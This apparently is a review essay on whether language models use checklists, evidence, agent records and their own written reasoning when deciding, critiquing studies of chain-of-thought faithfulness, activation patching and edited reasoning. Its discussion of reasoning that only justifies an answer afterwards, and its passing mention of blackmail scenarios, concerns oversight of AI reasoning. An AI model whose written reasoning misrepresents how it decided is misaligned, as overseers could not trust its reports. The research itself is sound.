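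Redefinitions are probably harder to follow when the model has to apply them repeatedly, because it can revert to the usual meaning at any step. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) redefined operators from Boolean logic, where AB normally means "A and B" and A+B means "A or B". One prompt defined AB as A+B, so that AB is true, rather than false, when A is true and B is false. Two of the models still often simplified such expressions by the usual rules. Some of their derivations were internally consistent but wrong under the prompt's definition, so checking each step against the one before would not have revealed the error.

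### Passages that contradict what the model learned

Suppose a model is given a passage that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and is then asked which city the tower is in. The model will answer Rome if it follows the passage and Paris if it relies on its training.

Estimates of how often models follow passages that contradict what they learned vary widely, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models kept the learned answer in 47 per cent of cases. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported the false answer, and models followed them in 96 per cent of cases. *Three Regimes* attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. This makes sense, because a passage with one swapped name may still describe the original answer elsewhere. However,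 the models also changed a great deal in those three years, so the passages may not explain the whole difference. The number of passages also seems to matter. In a 2022 study, models given 50 to 100 passages gave the learned answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictory passages lowered performance on every kind of task except those that mainly involve copying from the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop of any model, about 31 points, on tasks where the answer should come from the passage. Similarly, models could copy an edited checklist into a program's input much more reliably than they could base a decision on it.

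*Three Regimes* also cites a test that shows the reverse error. GPT-5.2 should have answered from its own knowledge, but a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent. Since the same model also relies on its training when it should follow the passage, a simple preference for one of them wouldn't cause both errors. The model behaves more like the grader who averages the checklist with her own impression, and the user can't easily tell it to use only the passage or only its training.

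In *Task Matters*, models relied more on their own knowledge when the passage they were given was less plausible, just as judges followed an absurd answer key less often than a believable one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages persuade models less when they concern facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicts persuasion better than how well known it is. If so, models are least persuaded by passages where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date. Judges, by contrast, mostly followed the reference on fast-changing facts. Their task was closer to copying, though, because they only had to compare an answer with a reference, not answer a question.

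A model may have no single mechanism that determines whether it follows the passage or its learned answer. Researchers have found that some attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text, favour the passage, while others favour the learned answer. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which these heads could swap roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

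### Why an irrelevant structure is a useful control

The text a model is given can also contain information that should settle a conflict within it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether models use such information in 500 fictional scenarios. In one, two sources disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. The first source was right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the second in four of eight. With two possible answers, four out of eight is no better than guessing, so the model should choose the first source's answer. When the researchers swap the two track records and change nothing else, the model should choose the second source's answer instead.

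In separate prompts, the researchers asked which source had the better record. They also swapped the order of the paragraphs without changing when the events happened, which should make no difference. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how far each change shifted the model's choices.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping records | Effect of paragraph order |
|---|---|---|---|
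| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

All seven models can identify the better source almost every time, but the swap changes every choice GPT-6 Sol makes and apparently none of Qwen3.8-27B's. Asking a model whether it understands a piece of information is therefore a poor test of whether the model will use that information.

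Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the evidence better by adding text just before the question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose. A second, called the ledger, organised the same facts by source. A third added a rule to the ledger, telling the model to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of the events. The control, which they call a sham, added source labels and organisational text. It was about as long as the ledger but contained no relevant facts.

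| Text added before the question | Paragraph order: 3.5-27B | 3.6-27B | 3.5-9B | Swapped records: 3.5-27B | 3.6-27B | 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Irrelevant structure | 16.0 | 11.7 | 34.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Facts in prose | 6.6 | 3.3 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Facts by source (ledger) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| Ledger and rule | 1.7 | 1.4 | 26.1 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 0.6 |

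The ledger nearly eliminated order effects in the two 27B models, reducing them from 41.8 to 2.1 points in one and from 26.7 to 2.2 in the other. But the control, which contained only irrelevant text, achieved 65 per cent of the first reduction and 61 per cent of the second, so the facts in the ledger can't account for that share of the improvement. The irrelevant text may have helped because it separated the last paragraph of evidence from the question, or because the labels indicated again that there was more than one source.

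For the 9B model, the control reverses the conclusion. The order effect is 16.7 points with no added text, 26.5 with the ledger and 34.9 with the irrelevant structure. The ledger therefore seems harmful compared with adding nothing, but its content seems to help compared with the irrelevant structure. The researchers had not specified in advance a test comparing the irrelevant structure with no added text, but the differences are far too large to be sampling noise.

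The control matters whenever researchers compare a prompt that contains a structure, such as a checklist, with one that doesn't. If accuracy is higher with the checklist, the cause could be its items, the extra length or the new position of the question. Comparing a checklist with an edited version of it largely avoids this problem, because the two have nearly the same length and format.

The content of the added text clearly mattered to the effect of swapping the records. Irrelevant text did not increase that effect, while restating the facts increased it in both 27B models. Organising the facts by source added little, but including the rule added another 39.2 and 47.2 points. The lack of a rule seems to have limited these models' use of the records more than unclear presentation did.

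The 9B model followed only part of the rule. Under the rule, the order of the text alone shouldn't determine which claim is better supported, but the order effect hardly changed. The model did respond to the part that says reports based on the same evidence don't count as independent support. The effect of giving two reports separate rather than shared evidence rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. A single score for following the rule would have hidden this difference.

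### When a model encodes a structure but doesn't use it

The Qwen models could report which source was better when asked. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap inside the network. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave a model the sequence of words from a long random walk across it, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. After enough steps, the model's internal representations came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words closer together.

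The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. Four open models got only about 40 per cent right on a 4-by-4 grid. For a rule that moves one square, picking any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33 per cent. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75 per cent. These models could therefore learn the rule and apply it when the prompt gave them the grid, but they made little use of the grid they had inferred from the walk.

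Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning that a researcher can detect it but it has no effect on the task in question. The same grid was useful when the random walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model reliably continued the walk with a valid neighbour. The model struggled when the walk was in the user's message and it had to give the next word in its reply, although its internal representation of the grid was just as good.

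Reasoning models did better but still made mistakes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both since replaced by newer models, solved some of the tasks when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested with written coordinates got nearly everything right. When asked, they also described the hidden grid correctly fairly often, though the scoring accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places.

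### Agents and their past experience

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by operating a website. Some agents keep a record of earlier attempts and receive parts of it with each new task. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of record. Raw experience is the full sequence of actions and results from a successful attempt, and condensed experience is a summary of the lessons from earlier attempts.

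Agents depended heavily on the raw record. GPT-5.2 completed 75.4 per cent of a set of simulated household tasks, but only 47.0 per cent after the researchers shuffled the steps in the records of its own earlier attempts. Qwen3-235B's success fell from 78.4 to 47.8 per cent when the researchers replaced a different set of records with irrelevant ones, but only to 77.6 per cent when they instead replaced its summaries with meaningless symbols.

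One explanation is that agents don't need the summary when they have the full record. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a web-browsing agent that received only summaries. Removing the summaries lowered its success on all four groups of tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or symbols made little consistent difference. This repeats the irrelevant-structure control and suggests that the benefit came largely from having some text there, not from the lessons in it. The test could easily have missed small effects, though, because the smallest group had 106 tasks, and chance alone could move a success rate of 40 per cent by about nine points either way.

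But the evidence doesn't fully support the claim that agents ignore summaries. One of the edits, which the researchers call corruption, replaced a few words with error codes and left most of the advice readable, so an agent could still have followed it. Many summaries also contain advice that a capable model would act on without being told, such as refining a search that returns the wrong results. Removing that advice wouldn't change the agent's actions even if the agent had read every word. A better test would add a specific, unusual recommendation to a summary and check whether the agent follows it.

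Some of the failures show that agents do follow summaries. In one case, a user wanted to know the refund for a cancelled order, including shipping. The agent's summary included advice not to open the order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited that advice, gave the total it could see, and failed the task. Without the summary, it opened the details and succeeded.

The effect of altering a record also depends on the task. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B did about equally well whichever record the researchers altered. On one set, its scores ranged from 62 to 65 per cent and were lowest when neither record was altered. A model that can already answer the questions has little need for either kind of record, whereas in a simulated household the raw record shows it a successful sequence of actions that it can largely copy.

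## Does the reasoning a model writes out carry its answer?

On some tasks, a model's answer depends heavily on the free-form reasoning it writes first. On others, it gives nearly the same answer however much of that reasoning researchers delete or spoil. As with checklists and traces, models tend to depend on the text most where they would struggle without it. The evidence is harder to interpret, though, because prose has no aggregation rule. (Whether the reasoning mentions everything that influenced the answer is a separate matter.)

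### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a chat model with 175 billion parameters answer questions from eight multiple-choice sets. The model wrote 100 samples of reasoning per question, typically about four sentences long. They cut each sample off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model already gave its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the reasoning did not change it.

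They plotted how often the shortened reasoning gave the same answer as the full reasoning, and measured the area above that curve. An area of 0 means cutting the reasoning never changed the answer. The table shows five of the eight sets.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
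| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of answers on AQuA, but less than 10 per cent on the three least affected datasets. The model could answer nearly all the ARC Easy questions without reasoning, so the reasoning had little left to change. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have made nearly as many answers wrong as it corrected.

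For the last column, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model then wrote the rest of the reasoning again from that point. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test, and answers changed somewhat more often on all eight sets. Part of that increase may be chance, because the model picks its words partly at random and a second attempt can end differently even without a mistake. Having the model rewrite the rest from the same point with no mistake added would show how often that happens.

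Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text to process before answering. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, which suggests the content mattered more than the exact words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, possibly because they can do more without it. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied the same two tests to reasoning that splits a question into smaller ones. Corrupting that reasoning changed the answer much more often than corrupting ordinary reasoning did.

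### Swapping the reasoning of two questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied Pearl's direct and indirect effects to reasoning by mixing two similar questions. One question was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan. GPT-4 wrote a variant with Neptune in place of Vulcan, and the researchers discarded poor variants by hand. A model then reasoned about each question separately, contrasting a god of the sea with a god of fire for Vulcan and describing two gods of the sea for Neptune.

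| | With the Vulcan reasoning | With the Neptune reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan question | Baseline | Indirect effect |
| Neptune question | Direct effect | Not used |

To measure the indirect effect, they keep the Vulcan question, insert the Neptune reasoning, and subtract the resulting accuracy from the baseline accuracy. A large drop means the answer depends on the reasoning. To measure the direct effect, they change the question to Neptune and keep the Vulcan reasoning. They interpret a large drop as reliance on the question. That interpretation makes sense only if "yes" is still scored as wrong, even though it is the right answer for Neptune.

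| Drop in accuracy, in points | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

In maths, ChatGPT nearly always followed the inserted reasoning, while GPT-4 often didn't. Paul and colleagues report that GPT-4 treated the inserted steps as wrong and went on to write correct ones. GPT-4 therefore seems to have read the reasoning and rejected it rather than ignored it.

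They also suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from relying on their reasoning. Llama-2 7B's results on GSM8K fit this well. The ordinary version has an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5, while the chat version has an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. But ChatGPT and Stable Vicuna, which were also trained on human feedback, have indirect effects of 57.8 and 45.1 on the same test, so human feedback can hardly be the whole explanation.

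They also find that longer reasoning has less influence on the answer. For Llama-3 70B, the indirect effect on GSM8K falls from 67 points on two-step problems to 0 on seven-step problems. Some of this decline probably comes from the measure itself, because accuracy can't drop by more than its starting value, and models usually get fewer of the longer problems right.

### What does an edited sentence imply?

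When somebody unticks one of seven items, the checklist implies a 6. The Neptune reasoning doesn't imply any particular answer to the Vulcan question, because it never mentions Vulcan. A model could read all of it and still answer "no" without making a mistake, but that would lower the indirect effect just as ignoring the reasoning would.

Even in arithmetic, a test that inserts a mistake into a model's reasoning can miss the mistake's effect. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent. After the researchers change 24 to 20, the model works out 6 per cent, which isn't among the options, and chooses 4.67 per cent. The researchers describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2 is closer to 6. If the model had chosen 7.2, it would have given its original answer,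 and the test would have recorded no effect even though the model had used the wrong number in its calculation.

Written reasoning may also mention a fact several times before stating the conclusion, so a researcher who edits one mention leaves the others in place. A checklist states each item once, so changing an item removes the old value.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, say that natural-language tasks generally have no unique, verifiable answer after an edit. They therefore use small networks of arithmetic operations, where a program can change one value and recompute the result. With ordinary prose, researchers usually count any change in the answer or ask another model whether the new conclusion fits the edited text. The first method counts irrelevant changes, and the second adds the judging model's errors.

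### Deleting one step from newer models' reasoning

Reasoning models write a long draft and then a separate answer, so the decision can differ from what the written reasoning supports in two places. Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps to test whether the draft's conclusion follows from its earlier steps. They also ask whether the answer agrees with the draft and depends on nothing else. A model could fail this second test by reasoning further while it writes the answer and reaching a different conclusion.

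Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 recent models on up to six tasks, using only the text the models returned. They split each response into sentences, removed one at a time, and put the rest into a new prompt with the original question. They defined necessity as the share of removals that changed the answer, and sufficiency as the share of sentences that brought back the original answer when the model was shown only that sentence and the question.

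| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

They conclude that the reasoning of most leading models is decorative and that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, genuinely uses its steps.

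The o4-mini result on film reviews is very hard to believe. The model sees the whole review, one sentence of analysis and a choice between "positive" and "negative", so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. It matched only 1.6 per cent of the time, which suggests that most replies contained no answer the researchers' program could read. Missing answers would also explain why shuffling the sentences changed the verdict 91 per cent of the time.

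Basu and Chakraborty corrected an error in their program, which had been misreading Claude's answers when Claude sorted news stories by topic. The correction raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27 to 86 per cent and lowered its necessity from 73 to 3.5 per cent. Some of the final results still combine low accuracy with high necessity. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 36 per cent accuracy and 76 per cent necessity on the same task. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to the model actually reaching wrong conclusions, but the pattern looks a lot like the one the error produced.

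An unreadable answer counts as a changed one, which can inflate the necessity scores, so the low scores are more trustworthy than the high ones. But even low scores don't show that the answer is independent of the reasoning. When Claude writes eleven steps towards a diagnosis and the last one names the disease, it can still copy the name after the third step is removed. Removing a step can also leave the answer unchanged because another step supports the same answer.

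Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out this kind of redundancy with a calculation. They argue that if a model has k separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/k. From this they infer that GPT-5.4's score of 0.1 per cent would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But their inequality sets an upper limit on k, not a lower one, so a model with two routes could have a necessity of zero.

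Their most useful experiment compares reviews that have one clear cue with reviews that have conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Removing a step from Claude's reasoning changed the verdict 3 per cent of the time when the cue was clear and 35 per cent when the cues conflicted. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8 and 28 per cent. The models may reason more carefully about mixed reviews, but any change to the text is also more likely to change a nearly balanced verdict.

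Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences between models to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Their comparison is weak evidence for this. They infer that Grok-4 wasn't trained this way from how it behaved in their tests, so its results can't also count as evidence for their explanation. Their two DeepSeek-R1 models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the output of a larger reasoning model. Basu and Chakraborty also cite RFEval, a 2026 benchmark by Han and colleagues that tests reasoning models by editing their reasoning. According to their summary, Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful while accuracy held steady.

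### Do the last steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at where in the reasoning an error does the most damage. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and scored the damage as the percentage by which the right answer's lead over the closest alternative shrank. A score of 100 means the lead disappeared, and a negative score means it grew.

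The study tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 problems per task. In school maths, the average scores were 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61 for Gemma, so all three depended heavily on the reasoning. In logic puzzles with invented words (PrOntoQA), DeepSeek-Coder scored 84 and Llama 21. Gemma scored −52, although it got 99 per cent of the puzzles right.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the negative score that Gemma had worked out its answers beforehand and treated the reasoning as a distraction. But if the text had not affected Gemma's answers, the score would have been close to zero. Some of the corruptions may also have supported the right answer. In one of their puzzles, Sam is a zumpus, the question is whether Sam is a wumpus, and the answer is "False". Changing a rule from "every" to "no" doesn't support "True", and it may even support "False".

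The paper's main claim is that influence peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm. The table gives the step at which corruption had the largest effect.

| Task | Number of steps | Llama-3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Matching brackets | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

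Only three of the nine peaks fall between 70 and 85 per cent. On the logic puzzles, two of the models peak at the last step, so there are no later steps to lose influence. The maths results fit the claim better, but they may only mean that the text already contained the answer by then. Corrupting step 7 of 8 leaves the first six steps intact, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that those six may be enough to reach the answer. A late step can therefore have little effect even in a model that relies completely on its reasoning.

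### Editing the reasoning behind a translation

Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, tried to correct errors in reasoning rather than introduce them. In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B translates "a chick's down" into Spanish. In its reasoning, the model chooses *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and its translation uses the wrong word.

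Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B translated English sentences into seven languages, and GPT-5.2 identified errors in their reasoning. Each model then translated again from an edited version of its own reasoning, with reasoning mode off. This tested whether editing the reasoning removed the error from the translation.

| Edit | Errors resolved, Qwen3-8B | Errors resolved, Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
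| Add a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", or remove the sentence | under 7% | 41–60% |
| Remove the sentence and reason again from there | 50–63% | not stated |
| Replace the reasoning with one written towards a reference translation | 72–84% | 83–88% |

Bao and Carpuat take the first row as a sign that Qwen barely conditions on individual steps. They may be right, but neither edit gives the model the correct word. A hedge leaves *plumilla* in the text, and removing one sentence from reasoning that averages 39 sentences may leave the same choice elsewhere. As with corrected checklists, the input that misled the model also stays in the prompt. The replacement in the last row probably works so well because it largely reveals the translation.

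Bilingual annotators confirmed 93 per cent of the errors GPT-5.2 had flagged in a sample of translations into Urdu, but only half of those in Spanish. Removing a wrongly flagged sentence shouldn't improve a translation. But wrong flags don't explain the Urdu results, where most of the errors were real and the small edits still resolved fewer than 1 per cent of them in Qwen's translations. Reasoning again after the removal made some translations worse overall, even when the original error disappeared.

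### Which cases should count?

Ye and colleagues included only problems that the model had answered correctly, so that failure at the task wouldn't be confused with ignoring the reasoning. Pan and Pan show that this restriction can change the result. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly, and A be 1 if it responds correctly to the edit. The share of successes among correct answers is E[AC]/E[C], and the share among all answers is E[A]. The difference between them is

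Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1).

The share of edits a model responds to correctly is the same for all problems as for those it solved only if solving a problem and responding correctly to its edit are uncorrelated. In the largest test, GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 per cent of 1,000 arithmetic problems. It responded correctly to 50.7 per cent of all the edits, but to 58.1 per cent of those on problems it had solved. This gap of 7.4 points is the covariance, about 0.038, divided by 0.515. The figures imply a share of only 43 per cent for the problems it had got wrong. The gaps for three other models were 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the first two could be due to chance.

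These figures don't transfer directly to tests of written reasoning. Pan and Pan changed a value in the problem and presented the edited problem as a new task, but didn't edit anything the model had written. The model needed correct arithmetic to succeed both before and after the edit, so some correlation between the two results was to be expected.

When the edit is to the reasoning, the bias could easily be in the opposite direction. The questions a model gets right include many that it can answer without reasoning, and an edit to the reasoning should affect those answers least. Keeping only correct answers could then make the model look less reliant on its reasoning than it is. In the formula, this corresponds to a negative covariance, which makes Δ negative. Follow rates for checklists are selective too, because they leave out cases where the model's decision didn't match its own checklist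 before the edit. Where C implies a decision for every case, researchers can at least report both figures.

### Text the model would not have written

Another weakness of inserted mistakes is that the model may react to how odd they are. Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios suggested this. Paul and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison, because they tested ChatGPT with both its own reasoning and GPT-4's. The indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with ChatGPT's own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On the causal questions it was 21.1 and 4.6, and in maths there was practically no difference. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it suggests that the source of the text can matter more for a judgement than for a calculation.

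Researchers try to keep the text they insert plausible. Lanham and colleagues judged at least 80 per cent of the mistakes they inserted to be plausible. Ye and colleagues measured how surprising the corrupted text was to the tested model. For maths, they rejected any text more than 1.5 times as surprising as the original. For the other two tasks the limit was 3.5 times, which could let some strange sentences through.

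*LIFT* (2025) turns to cutting the reasoning short as a check that doesn't depend on inserted text. It compares the log-probability of the answer given the full reasoning with the log-probability when step i and everything after it are missing:

sᵢ = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁).

Here q is the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. If the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. Cutting the reasoning short avoids showing the model a strange sentence, but models also rarely answer after reasoning that stops halfway. The score measures the combined effect of all the missing steps, so a high value for step 2 may be entirely due to step 5.

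### Looking inside the network

A third option is to change the model's internal state without changing the text. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers run the model twice, for example with and without reasoning, and save the activations from one run. They then repeat the other run, replacing its activations at a chosen layer and position with the saved ones. If this moves the answer towards that of the run they saved from, the copied activations contained something that affects the answer.

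The choice of layer matters because information moves between positions. Suppose the reasoning contains the result of a sum, and layer 10 copies that result to the position where the model will write its answer. Overwriting the reasoning in layer 5 can change the answer, but overwriting it in layer 20 may do nothing, because the result has already been copied. Someone testing only layer 20 would wrongly conclude that the model had bypassed its reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn about this ambiguity in their own patching experiments.

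Several recent studies suggest that one piece of reasoning can contain both steps that help produce the answer and steps that justify it afterwards. Pan and Pan cite work by Li and colleagues (2026) that compared when a model settled on an answer internally with when its written reasoning reached that answer. The two matched only 61.9 per cent of the time on average. Basu and Chakraborty describe *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which corrupts maths reasoning and scores each step by how much it affects the answer, both when the other steps are intact and when they are not. The second condition can detect steps that matter but seem useless when another intact step contains the same information.

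Basu and Chakraborty also describe *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2026), which found that written reasoning and memory compete to determine a model's answer. In distilled models, the answer usually came from memory, and the model then wrote reasoning to justify it. This fits poorly with Basu and Chakraborty's own result for maths, in which the distilled DeepSeek models seemed to need almost every step of their reasoning.

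Feature ablation removes something from a model's internal state instead of copying something into it. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a small number of features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. They ran five models of up to 9 billion parameters on each question with and without reasoning, and identified the features active at the point of answering in both runs. They then subtracted those features from the run without reasoning and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

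Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the drop. A question with above-average overlap between the two runs had a 54 per cent chance of an above-average drop, instead of 50.

The drop was usually largest in the middle to late layers. In the Qwen3 models it was large across most of the network, but in Llama-3.1 8B it appeared in only a few layers. A researcher who picked one of Llama's other layers would have found little effect, and might have concluded that its reasoning was only a justification for its answer.

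Wang and colleagues interpret a large drop in the answer's probability as a sign of faithful reasoning, but a model that bypassed its reasoning could produce the same result. If it worked out its answer from the question both times, the runs with and without reasoning would share features that lead to the answer or represent it. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability in either run, and Wang and colleagues did find similar drops in both. They also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, which excludes the cases where reasoning clearly changed the answer. The experiment shows that the two runs rely on common features, but not that the run with reasoning got them from the written text.

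The order of a model's layers is also easy to confuse with the order in which it writes. Basu and Chakraborty read off the provisional answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at each layer in 15 maths problems and found that it stopped changing at layer 7 of 28. They take this to mean that the model had decided before its reasoning could contribute. But all the reasoning is already in the context when the model computes its answer, so the first seven layers can use it too, and an answer fixed by layer 7 could still have come straight from the last line of the reasoning.

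## What makes a structure govern the decision?

People who want a model to decide by a structure can instruct it to in the prompt, train it to, or build a system in which the decision depends only on the structure. Prompting works well for some large models on some tasks. Training often does more to make a model's decisions agree with its own structure than to make them change correctly when the structure is edited. A system built so that the decision depends only on the structure can guarantee that the decision follows from it, but not that the structure contains the real reasons for the decision.

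### Telling the model that the structure may have changed

The doctor who unticks a symptom knows she is overruling the model, but the standard prompt doesn't tell the model that it has been overruled. Somov and colleagues therefore tried two stronger prompts. The "detailed" prompt warns that someone may have altered the structured reasoning block from outside, and tells the model to follow the block if it contradicts the original context. The "max detailed" prompt calls the block "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and tells the model to follow it even against common sense and world knowledge.

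They conclude that stronger prompts bring limited and inconsistent gains. Their main table supports this, but it covers only Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B. The appendix covers all twelve models, and some of the larger ones improved a great deal. This table shows F_Strong under each prompt, with the follow rate in the last column.

| Task and model | Standard | Detailed | Max detailed | Follow rate, standard → max |
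|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 43% → 48% |
| AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 14B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 53% → 73% |
| AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 59% → 90% |
| AVeriTeC, Llama-3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 73% → 85% |
| RiceChem, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 77% → 61% |
| RiceChem, Qwen-3 32B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 88% → 89% |
| RiceChem, Qwen3-235B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 84% → 92% |
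| CRUXEval, Qwen3-235B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 20% → 19% |

On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 32B went from following three in five edits to nine in ten. Somov and colleagues also say that once the prompt mentions possible edits, more forceful wording adds little. That is true on RiceChem, but on AVeriTeC the most forceful wording produced about two thirds of Qwen-3 32B's gain and most of Qwen-3 14B's.

Across the twelve models, average F_Strong rises only from 0.46 to 0.51 on AVeriTeC and from 0.46 to 0.48 on RiceChem. But F_Strong can hide an improvement in models that rarely agree with their own checklist. Llama-3.2 3B's grade matched the edited RiceChem checklist in 21 per cent of cases under the standard prompt and 57 per cent under the strongest one. Its F_Strong rose only from 0.05 to 0.11, because its grade still seldom matched the checklist it had written.

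Two of the worst results probably have little to do with following edits. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on AVeriTeC fell from 40 per cent to 4 and then to 0 as the prompt got stronger, probably because even fewer of its replies contained a readable verdict. Somov and colleagues don't explain the drop. Qwen-3 8B may have had a milder version of the same problem. Its accuracy fell from 63 to 39 per cent and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.44, while its follow rate rose slightly.

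The prompts also help distinguish rejection from bypass, because a warning should mainly help a model that has been rejecting edits as mistakes. The large models improved on AVeriTeC, which suggests that they had been rejecting many of the edits. The stronger prompts don't supply a formula for the verdict, so the improvement also suggests that the missing formula wasn't the main obstacle.

On CRUXEval, the warning made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B, which fits bypass better. This interpretation is less certain because the warning uses the term "structured reasoning block", which is explained in the RiceChem prompt but never appears in the CRUXEval prompt. In the CRUXEval prompt, the structure is called a trace, and the model still has to give the function's return value. The model may not have applied the warning to the trace.

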